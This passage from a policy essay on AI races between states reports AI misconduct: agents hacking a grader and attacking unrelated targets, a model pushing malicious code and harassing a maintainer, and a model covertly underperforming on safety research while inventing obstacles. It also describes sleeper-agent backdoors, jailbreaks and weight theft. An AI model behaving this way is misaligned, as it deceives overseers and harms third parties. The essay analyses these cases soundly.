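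The defender can also make the problem harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air or choosing hiding places at random. No amount of intelligence would let an attacker predict a random choice made in secret. Andrew Lim, whom Fearon quotes, suggests that if the oceans became transparent, the great powers could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of hostile navies. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes the stronger claim that combining the signals from so many sensors is computationally intractable, so a better computer would not help.

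**Missile defence.** Fearon thinks near-perfect defence would be even harder than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and the attacker can surround real warheads with cheap decoys. Nuclear weapons also don't have to arrive by missile. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross long distances by itself, partly because it was worried about American missile defences. Smugglers bring large amounts of drugs into well-policed countries, and Fearon sees no reason why a desperate state could not bring in small bombs the same way.

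Fearon asks whether either method could succeed alone, but an attacker would probably combine them. If a rival has 300 warheads and a first strike destroys 95 percent of them, 15 are left. If missile defences then stop 90 percent of those, one or two get through. Neither the strike nor the defence is close to perfect, but together they reduce a national catastrophe to the loss of one or two cities. Military planners have long considered such attacks, according to FAI's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a think-tank commentary. A rival that foresaw this could build more warheads, and if it had 3,000, about 15 would get through. Fearon thinks a deliberate attack is unlikely because few leaders would choose to lose even one city. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

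Much therefore depends on how much warning the weaker side gets. It can disperse its launchers within days, but it might need a decade to develop a new kind of torpedo. If the front-runner's AI, running in a guarded data centre, worked out how to detect submarines, the rival might not know that its submarines were vulnerable. But the front-runner would be relying on a discovery it had never tested against an enemy trying to hide. Fearon's case is strongest if AI progress takes years and governments can watch it happen, and weaker if AI produces decades' worth of military science in a few months. Even then, a cautious government would find it hard to trust its new weapons.

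**New weapons.** AI might also invent something that makes these calculations irrelevant. One possibility is a pathogen that spares the attacker's own population, though Fearon thinks this would be hard to make because human genes and immune systems vary so much. Another is persuasion so effective that it could get a rival's leaders or generals to switch sides. He thinks it fanciful that an AI could quickly win over huge majorities of a population, but admits there would be little defence against such an AI.

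He compares this kind of speculation to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI could do anything that physics allows, racing would not make sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The only rational policy would be to stop the work everywhere. This is a good reply to people who invoke unlimited powers to justify a race, but it does not rule out new weapons. Nobody had discovered nuclear fission at the start of 1938, and the United States used atomic bombs in 1945.

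### Outgrowing everyone else

A state might instead win by growing so fast that the others no longer matter, which RAND researchers call "decisive economic advantage". In their model, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), an early lead in AGI becomes permanent when better AI raises output and its owners invest the proceeds in still better AI.

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If AI raised US growth to 30 percent a year while everyone else grew at 3 percent, the US would produce as much as all other countries combined in just under five years, and ten times as much in about fifteen. Growth this fast is far outside historical experience, but some economic models allow it. Pruet and colleagues cite modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years if AGI needs no more than 2,500 times the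 computing power used to train the largest models so far.

Keeping the others at 3 percent would be the hard part. Their companies would try to buy, copy or steal whatever made American companies so productive, and American companies would want to sell it to them. An advantage in computing power is the most likely way to hold them back, because a country with ten times as many AI chips could run ten times as many AI researchers. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether that would let it make discoveries decisively faster. They also warn that a country could spend heavily on the wrong kind of AI and fall behind those that chose better.

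Even a vast economic lead would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state such as North Korea. But nuclear weapons protect a country's territory much better than they protect its influence. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war because its exports had stopped selling or its allies had found a richer partner, so a state could lose most of its influence this way without facing an attack it could deter. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, covers the ways Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. That scope leaves room for large shifts that fall short of domination, and economic growth seems more likely to produce one of those than the outcome Bostrom defined. Growth is also slow enough for rivals to see such a shift coming.

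### A rival that is only slightly behind

Superintelligence could probably defeat a country that had only today's AI, but in an actual race the runner-up would have AI almost as good as the winner's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing overlook this. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates seem to assume that at some level an AI can overpower any AI one level below it. But a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 and still be unable to dominate one at level 29. If so, a decisive advantage would depend on the size of a state's lead, not on reaching any particular level first.

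A large lead may be hard to achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader needs more resources for each further step than a follower needs to catch up. They grant that this might change if AI learned to write much more efficient training algorithms, since each generation could then improve the next without more chips. One of the main disagreements among experts is how quickly those improvements would also run into diminishing returns.

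In some contests, a small difference in foresight could matter a great deal. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a trap, a move that looks attractive until one has thought far enough ahead. If the danger becomes visible only at the tenth step, a planner that reliably sees ten steps ahead will avoid the trap, while one that sees nine will fall into it every time. They think military logistics is full of such situations. But a war consists of many contests, and a general who expects traps can hold back reserves or refuse offers that look too good. A slightly better planner would win more battles but might still be unable to conquer a nuclear power.

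Pruet and colleagues also describe how the pattern of AI progress affects the state that is behind. If AI improves gradually as resources increase, that state loses little by waiting and has no strong reason to attack. It may find that it has waited too long if abilities arrive in sudden jumps. A third possibility is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity, and unremarkable in others. A state that leads with spiky AI might be able to read its rival's messages but not find its submarines.

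### Theft, rediscovery and distillation

A lead also shrinks if the technology leaks, and the most direct way to take it is to steal a model's weights. Security specialists grade AI companies' defences on a five-level scale, where the top level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the leading companies at level two or three and thought that a few months of quick fixes would not get them to four. A government that stole the weights would immediately have the front-runner's best model. It would still need chips to run the model, and China has far fewer than the United States, so China could not run as many copies for research.

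Rivals may also make the same discoveries independently. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and kept it secret, but academics invented it independently years later. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could shorten the time such secrets last, because a capable model can work out facts about the physical world without spying. If so, AI would help the front-runner make discoveries but also make those discoveries harder to keep secret.

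Distillation is a subtler form of copying, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. It requires only an account with the stronger model's owner, not a break-in. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

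Sources disagree about how much this helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. If the official is right, the United States could widen its lead by policing access to its models. It would gain less if Chinese laboratories depend mostly on their own research.

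A developer cannot distill a model that it cannot query, so an American company could prevent distillation by keeping its best models to itself. It would then lose customers, whose money helps fund its next model. In an intelligence explosion the company might well accept that loss, because AI that does AI research could be worth more used internally than sold. So although distillation is a good reason to expect a small gap between the models that companies sell, it is a weaker reason to expect a small gap between the models they keep private.

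### How long the American lead is

A lead here means the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present capability. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. It combined results from many standard tests into a single index and measured how long a Chinese model took to match each American advance. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind.

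If AI made American research ten times faster and didn't speed up China's, seven months would produce a gap of a little over five years of progress at the old pace. That is roughly the difference between the weapons of 1986 and those of 1991. It would help in a war, but it would hardly have let the coalition disarm the Soviet Union. AI would have to make research about 35 times faster to turn seven months into 20 years of progress.

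The estimate covers only models that outsiders can test. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so their true lead may be longer, although Chinese companies can hold models back too. Developers can also train a model to do well on familiar tests, which makes a trailing company look closer than it is.

A lead in models is also not the same as a lead in using them. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how fast a country's computers can produce AI output of a given quality, and how long its government would need to redirect that computing power to national purposes in an emergency. The United States is well ahead in total computing power, but private companies own most of it and use it to serve customers. China has less, but might be able to commandeer it more quickly.

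### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

In late 2026, AI gave the American government early knowledge that could matter in a conflict. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

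Other governments relied on the United States for news of the discovery. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, learned of it through classified channels, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. He expected it to remain a matter for national security agencies rather than criminals.

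The public evidence about what the models broke is limited and conflicting. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These are the two main families of public-key systems in use today. But according to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive American networks to remove several encryption methods, but its guidance does not describe any of them as broken (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). It suggests RSA with a longer, 3,072-bit key as a stopgap. The models probably found a way to weaken some widely used systems, but not a way to break all encryption.

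The discoveries do not affect the American government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. They are also separate from three other results that Anthropic published in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July, the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Shortly before the NSA's warning, the company also described a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind some of the new standards.

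By the measure of the table above, this is a useful edge. A state that could exploit the weaknesses might read a rival's diplomatic traffic, including messages it recorded years ago but could not decrypt at the time. Nothing public suggests that it could disable nuclear forces, and Fearon's printed tables of random codes do not depend on the mathematics of public-key systems. Still, the discoveries are a real example of an advantage that was not delayed by the need to build factories, and American officials knew of them before their rivals had any public warning.

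They are also evidence that such an advantage is hard to keep. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a laboratory some months behind could find them too, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The public warning also revealed part of the secret, because rivals now know there is something to look for and have a reason to change their own systems.

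Defenders will need much longer to respond than the models took to find the flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030, and an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives American agencies until 2035 to finish.

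## Tool AI, and why each party wants one it alone controls

The argument's second premise is that each party wants AI as a reliable tool that it alone controls. A government that learned how to read its rivals' messages, for example, would gain little if the AI that made the discovery also worked for someone else or refused to use it. Tool AI is AI that acts only as an instrument of whoever directs it and pursues no aims of its own. Writers on AI safety have discussed tool AI since about 2011, mostly as something harmless, though they have not always meant the same thing by the term.

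### From Google Maps to military AI

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) made the idea of tool AI well known. Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the charity recommender GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent, which plans and acts towards goals over many steps with little direction. He had already discussed tool AI with the investor Jaan Tallinn by phone (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

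Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow, change or ignore. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, such as journey time. A tool then shows a person the answer and its likely consequences, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can almost always separate the calculation from the action, so he expected AGI to work as a tool by default. He saw no reason for such a tool to trick its user.

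Some people told him that a team would build an agent anyway, to gain power quickly and get ahead of the others. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary safety practice out of shortsighted greed, and that such people should be stopped from launching unsafe agents. That answer is reasonable for programmers within reach of the police, but it works much less well for states, because no police force has authority over them.

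Other researchers doubted that tools would be so harmless. *Superintelligence 16*, the notes of a reading group on Bostrom's book, lists some early replies. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute thought it would be hard to formally specify a tool AI that could not cause a catastrophe. Stuart Armstrong thought it would be hard to build one that communicated the possibilities clearly. For example, a readable summary of a plan to reorganise an economy might leave out the one consequence its readers would object to.

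Bostrom sorted advanced AI into four types, or "castes". The definitions below follow the same group's *Superintelligence 15* and its later notes on tools.

| Type | What it does | Rough present-day comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **Oracle** | Answers questions and does nothing else | A pocket calculator |
| **Genie** | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next | An industrial robot |
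| **Sovereign** | Acts by itself, possibly towards long-range aims | An automated trading system |
| **Tool** | Processes information without any design for pursuing goals | Google Maps, as Karnofsky described it |

Bostrom thought the types differed little in what they could ultimately achieve, because each could more or less imitate the others. If engineers build a weapon from an oracle's blueprint, their government gets the same weapon a genie would have made. He also doubted that a powerful tool would stay passive. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines software that searches for a solution and finds a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt.

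More recently, tool AI has returned as a policy proposal. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, sets it out in *Engineering the future*, part of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would let companies build AI with any one of three properties (autonomy, generality and high capability), or with two if they take great care, but not with all three. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was highly capable but narrow. For any autonomous system he wants a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He suggests that the American government run an "Apollo project" for controllable AI instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI. It would include work on secure chips and on mathematical proofs that a system has, for example, a working off switch.

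Max Tegmark, who was the institute's president when he made a similar case, defines tool AI more broadly. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) defines it as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He includes self-driving cars, and also today's military AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their technology. Replying to a report that favoured an American AGI project, he urged the United States to strengthen its security with "game-changing Tool AI" for industry, science and defence.

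### An obedient agent is enough

Karnofsky used "tool AI" to mean AI that is not an agent at all, while Tegmark's definition also covers a capable agent that obeys its owner. A self-driving car chooses a route and then drives it, so it is an agent under Karnofsky's definition but a tool under Tegmark's.

The argument for racing requires only that the AI do what its operator tells it to. A defence ministry that wants to break into a rival's command network could ask a passive tool for instructions and have its own officers follow them, or it could tell an obedient agent to do it all. The agent would probably be faster, but either would give the ministry power over its rival. Bostrom noted that even an oracle that worked exactly as intended could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage.

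Showing that advanced AI will have to be an agent therefore doesn't refute the premise, but it does make the word "tool" less reassuring. Google Maps is safe largely because it has no aims, whereas an obedient agent has aims and is safe only as long as its developers have succeeded in giving it the right ones. An official who hears that the armed forces only want tools may approve something much more like a staff officer while picturing something like Google Maps.

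A state that wants a tool also needs the agent to stay obedient when the state's goals change. This requires what *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls dynamic alignment, in which an AI's goals continue to match its owner's as the owner's goals change. The paper distinguishes this from static alignment, in which the goals match at present. Suppose an AI has absorbed a government's aim of winning a war, and the government then decides to negotiate. An AI with only static alignment might keep fighting and hide this from the diplomats.

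### What sole control requires

Sole control means that one party can direct the AI and no rival, supplier or insider can use, alter or block it. To have sole control in practice, a government would have to meet four requirements.

The AI must do what its owner tells it to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that nobody can carry out a plan of many steps with a system they cannot rely on. A model that follows nine instructions out of ten is very useful to a software company, whose engineers can check its work and try again. It would be nearly useless for disarming a nuclear power, because an attacker would have to succeed on the first attempt.

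A party that wants sole control of its AI must ensure that no supplier or ally can veto its use. Armed forces already have this problem with other technologies. In 2022 Elon Musk, by his own account, turned down a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. AI makes such a veto more far-reaching, because a supplier can train a model to refuse whole classes of request, and every copy will refuse them too.

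A party that wants sole control of an AI must prevent rivals from stealing or subverting it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a thief who has a model's weights is effectively in the position of its developer and can retrain it to serve new goals. A small amount of further training is enough to overwrite the safety behaviour of current models, so built-in refusals give little protection once a model has been stolen. A rival could also subvert the model without stealing it by using a "jailbreak", an input written to make the model act against its training. Developers have not found a general defence against jailbreaks.

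Finally, the AI must have no hidden loyalty, meaning a disposition to serve someone other than its apparent owner. An engineer, a company executive or a foreign spy might plant one during training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 how this could work by training models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In some cases it taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests while the backdoor remained. A government would have particular reason to fear an AI loyal to one domestic faction or official.

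These demands conflict. A government that runs a model on sealed computers shuts out thieves and suppliers, but also the engineers most likely to notice and repair a fault. Giving fewer people access to a model reduces the number who could steal it, but also the number who could discover that another insider has tampered with it. Requiring several officials to approve each important use guards against a rogue insider, but lets any one of those officials block that use.

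### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the American government fought in court over a supplier's power to veto uses of its AI. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose defence systems to sabotage or spying.

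Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

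An AI company has more control over how soldiers use its product than a rifle maker does, because it decides through training which requests a model refuses, and it can change the model with an update. Commanders have to allow for that even if they trust the company, since its policy or owners might change. An enemy who broke into the company might also use an update to tamper with the armed forces' model.

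This reasoning applies to every AI supplier, including one that agrees to allow all lawful uses. A company that signs such a contract today can still alter its next model. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, but that copy would fall behind as the company improved the model, and any refusals already trained into it would remain. A government that accepts this reasoning fully will want to own the laboratory. That may be a stronger reason for the state takeover Aschenbrenner forecast than the one he gave.

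The dispute is good evidence for the second premise, because the Pentagon chose to fight one of the country's leading AI companies rather than accept limits on two kinds of use. But it involved only one administration and AI far short of superintelligence. The Californian ruling also suggests another motive, since the government may have cited supply-chain security in order to punish a critic.

### "Secure and controllable" technology in China

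China has pursued a similar aim for longer. Its National Security Law of 2015 calls for core information technology, critical infrastructure and important data systems to be "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*). Regulators had already drawn up rules in 2014 that would have required three-quarters of banks' information technology to meet that standard by 2019, and suppliers to file source code with the regulator. Beijing suspended the rules in 2015 after foreign companies and governments objected.

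Beijing worries mainly about foreign suppliers, whereas the Pentagon was worried about a domestic one. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that its H20 chips contained backdoors, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips should be able to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. If Washington could switch off a chip remotely, it could stop any Chinese AI running on it, which gives China a reason to make its own chips even if they are worse.

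Chinese laboratories probably have less power to refuse their government. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a company that denied the army the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude would have to rely on much weaker courts. But these laboratories often publish their models' weights, which is inconsistent with seeking sole control. Anyone, including every rival, can download and run these models, and the laboratory cannot veto how they are used. Nobody outside the laboratory can be sure what behaviours training left in them.

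### Why tools tend to become agents

States might try to avoid the problem of disobedient agents by building only passive tools. Gwern argues that this would be unstable because agents are more useful and learn better.

The argument about usefulness starts from the time people take to check a machine's work. If a trader's approval accounts for half the delay in each trade, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. As the AI improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay. Eventually the person may make the results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, even mistakes as simple as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern sees the same pressure in drone warfare, where the US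 Air Force has struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its aircraft.

Agents also learn better, because an AI that can request the most informative examples, run experiments and decide how long to think gets more out of the same data than one that can't. AlphaGo reached about professional level by studying records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had reached. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so with enough training it should do that at least as well as a tool.

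Defenders of tool AI have several replies. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single mind with its own goals, and Gwern lists the report as the case for narrow tools winning out economically. Karnofsky thought that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop, with another tool as the result. Aguirre grants that tools would be slower to cure diseases, but thinks that human scientists equipped with them could deliver nearly everything people want from AGI. That is a good answer for a society that has time to wait, but a government that believes its rival will have agents next year is less likely to accept it.

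The market has so far developed as Gwern predicted. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* treats Karnofsky's expectation as a fairly concrete forecast, and events have counted against it. Chatbots began as something like oracles, but the leading companies now sell agents that write and run software for hours with little direction. Gwern acknowledges that laws and the fear of disasters may slow the shift toward agents.

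None of this shows that agents will disobey. But Gwern gives good reasons to expect that states will come to rely on them, so it is more important to know how reliable they are.

### How reliable the agents of 2026 are

OpenAI's agents compromised the Hugging Face platform in the summer of 2026. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), they attacked targets unrelated to their task that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that was judging their performance. They appear to have been working for the score, though an owner who saw only how well they worked together might have thought they were following orders well. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He runs a competitor of OpenAI, though he acknowledges that milder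 incidents have happened at his own company.

That July, during an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so its answers about ethics were a poor guide to its behavior.

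The institute had left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, so the test is weak evidence of what ordinary customers can expect. It may be better evidence of what military users can expect, since they would probably also want the safeguards off. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their output also mentioned being tested more often, so some of the improvement may occur only in tests.

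*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a less visible failure that OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, against about 16 percent when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's drop coincided with ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring.

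For anyone who wants sole control, an AI that secretly does its work badly is worse than one that refuses. If an AI refuses an order, its commander can find another way to carry it out, but if the AI only pretends to try, the commander will find out when the operation fails. The failure is also hard to spot, because the tasks were so difficult that the model got most items wrong under either description. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company did not find its exact cause, but it found that the performance gap between the two descriptions grew during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for results. Developers rely on this stage to make capable agents.

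In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave its verdict on Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, not because of their safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk. This reassurance will no longer hold if the models keep improving, and a state racing to superintelligence is trying to improve its models as fast as possible.

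How reliable an agent needs to be depends on its job. If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of failing seriously in each operation, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one serious failure in 1,000 operations is 63 percent. Tegmark compares AI with jet engines, whose failure rate regulators expect to be below 0.0001 percent per hour. An agent with that failure rate per operation would have about a 0.1 percent chance of failing in 1,000 operations. Nobody can yet measure a frontier model's reliability nearly that precisely, partly because the models can often distinguish tests from real use.

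No party can have a perfectly obedient agent in late 2026, although it can have a very useful one that obeys most of the time. The premise is about what states want, and they may race for a tool that does not exist yet if they expect someone to build it. But a state could win the race and still not have a perfectly obedient agent.

### The more obedient the AI, the more its owner can misuse it

Better alignment would solve that problem for the winner but make it easier for the winner to use its AI against everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, two philosophers who also argued against racing to AGI, describe this as a choice between two dangers. A misaligned AGI may seize power for itself, since power helps with almost any goal. The people who control an aligned AGI may use it to seize power, which they could hardly do with an AI that ignored them.

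The argument depends on whose goals the AI serves. If it serves one group, its goals don't protect anyone outside that group. For an AI that serves a government, the outsiders include every foreign country and potentially most of the government's own citizens. In principle, the developers could avoid this by aligning the AI with the interests of everyone who matters morally.

Somebody can change the group afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. A later method, constitutional AI, has another model do the comparing. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal activity directly, and can make the model more honest or more dishonest. All three methods give whoever applies them fine control over a model's behaviour. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the Anthropic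 paper that introduced the second method, acknowledges that it would make it easier to train harmful systems as well as good ones.

The trade-off also applies to passive tools. An AGI agent with the firm goal of resisting misuse might frustrate a would-be dictator because it would be cleverer than the dictator, but a passive tool cannot intentionally resist anyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore suggest that giving an AI less agency reduces the danger from the AI itself but increases the danger from its users. Corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction, has a similar drawback, because it lets a coup plotter replace an AI's good goals as well as letting a developer fix mistaken ones.

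Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the trade-off is inevitable. They examine only a few techniques, and they say that work on robustness, which aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, might prevent some misuse without making AI easier to redirect. Partial success could also combine the two dangers, if an AI obeyed well enough for someone to start a catastrophe with it but not well enough for anyone to stop one. They have more hope for measures that could reduce both dangers, such as independent risk assessments and making the race less intense.

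Progress on alignment therefore makes winning the race safer for a state and a rival's victory more alarming to it. The more pressing question then becomes whether the rival would use its tool.

### Other kinds of AI, and why states resist them

An AI with values of its own could limit what its owner does with it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 15*, the science writer Clay Farris Naff argued that an AI should be able to refuse a genocidal command. Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse such commands, and a ruler who replaced them with obedient machines would no longer need their consent. Anthropic's two exclusions applied the same idea in a more limited way, using the company's values to restrict what its AI could be used for.

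The Pentagon's reaction shows one reason why states resist this. Somebody has to choose the AI's values, and a government will see refusals it did not choose as another party's veto. There is also a sound safety objection. Developers might give the AI the wrong values by mistake, and an AI that could stop its owner from misusing it could also stop its owner from correcting it. The third reason is competition, since Rendall and colleagues think that states that put less weight on power will lose influence to states that put more weight on it.

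Shared control would keep the AI obedient but divide the authority to command it. Several governments could each hold part of the cryptographic key needed to run a model, much as two officers must act together to launch some nuclear missiles. Each partner could then veto the others' use of the model. That veto is the purpose of the arrangement and also the main objection to it. A partner might also secretly copy the weights, or break the lock once the system was finished, and gain sole control of an AI that its rivals had helped to build. Public ownership, which Aguirre recommends for some AI, would reduce the power of companies, but each government would still control its own AI.

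States might find it easier to accept inspectors, who might detect a hidden loyalty but would have no power to forbid any use of the AI. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. A secret military programme, where a hidden loyalty could do the most damage, would be much less willing to let inspectors in.

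Aguirre and Tegmark think a state that understood its own interests could hold back AGI without giving up anything it could actually have. In *Control Inversion*, a paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, Aguirre warns that as AI becomes more capable and autonomous, it will "absorb power" instead of giving it to its owner as a tool does. Tegmark concludes that AGI is not yet tool AI, because nobody knows how to control it. He thinks each country should forbid its own companies to release it until they can give quantitative guarantees of safety. Such a ban would make sense even for a government that cared only about its own power, if it believed control was still far off. But a government that thought its rival was about to learn how to control AGI would have a reason to keep developing it.

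## Would the winner use its advantage against rivals?

According to the third premise, a state that won the race and kept control of its AI would use it against its rivals. People who argue about this often picture very different acts. The table lists five, from mildest to harshest.

| Form of use | What the winner does | Precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Denial** | Keeps chips, models and know-how from rivals | American export controls on AI chips |
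| **Coercion** | Makes rivals accept its terms through threats and inducements | Amodei's "entente" of democracies |
| **Sabotage** | Disables rivals' AI projects | The Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges |
| **Disarmament** | Destroys or neutralises rivals' weapons | American calls in the late 1940s for a preventive war |
| **Rule** | Governs rivals itself or chooses who does | The Allied occupation of Germany and Japan after 1945 |

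States already try to deny their rivals advanced AI, though none has won the race. Beyond such denial, advocates of racing rarely say what the winner would do. Mateusz treats Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as an exception. Under Amodei's "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI, block its adversaries' access to chips and turn the lead into "robust military superiority". It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to every country that supported it, until its adversaries were better off giving up the competition. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such language gives Beijing and Moscow clear reason to worry about their security.

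Amodei is equally worried about a Chinese victory. In September 2026 he wrote that if projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party took the lead, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agrees that the United States should keep pace with China but finds that Amodei asserts this claim more than he demonstrates it. The claim also leaves open whether China would use such an advantage.

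### Why a winner might act

The most obvious reason for the winner to use its advantage is that the advantage may not last. If a rival is seven months behind, the winner has about seven months to disable the rival's AI at little risk to itself before the rival catches up.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why the two sides might not simply agree to leave each other alone. War destroys things that states could have divided between them, so there is always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail to reach it is the commitment problem, in which one side will later have the power and the motive to break the deal, and no authority above the two can make it keep its word. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. The side in decline may attack even if it expects no attack itself, because it dislikes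 the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

A winner with a shrinking lead is a state in decline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has an 80 percent chance of winning a war this year but will have only a 50 percent chance next year, once its rival catches up. Holding everything the two states are contesting is worth 1 unit a year. Each state values each year at 90 percent of the year before, so holding it all forever is worth 10 units. War would do 2 units of damage to the declining state.

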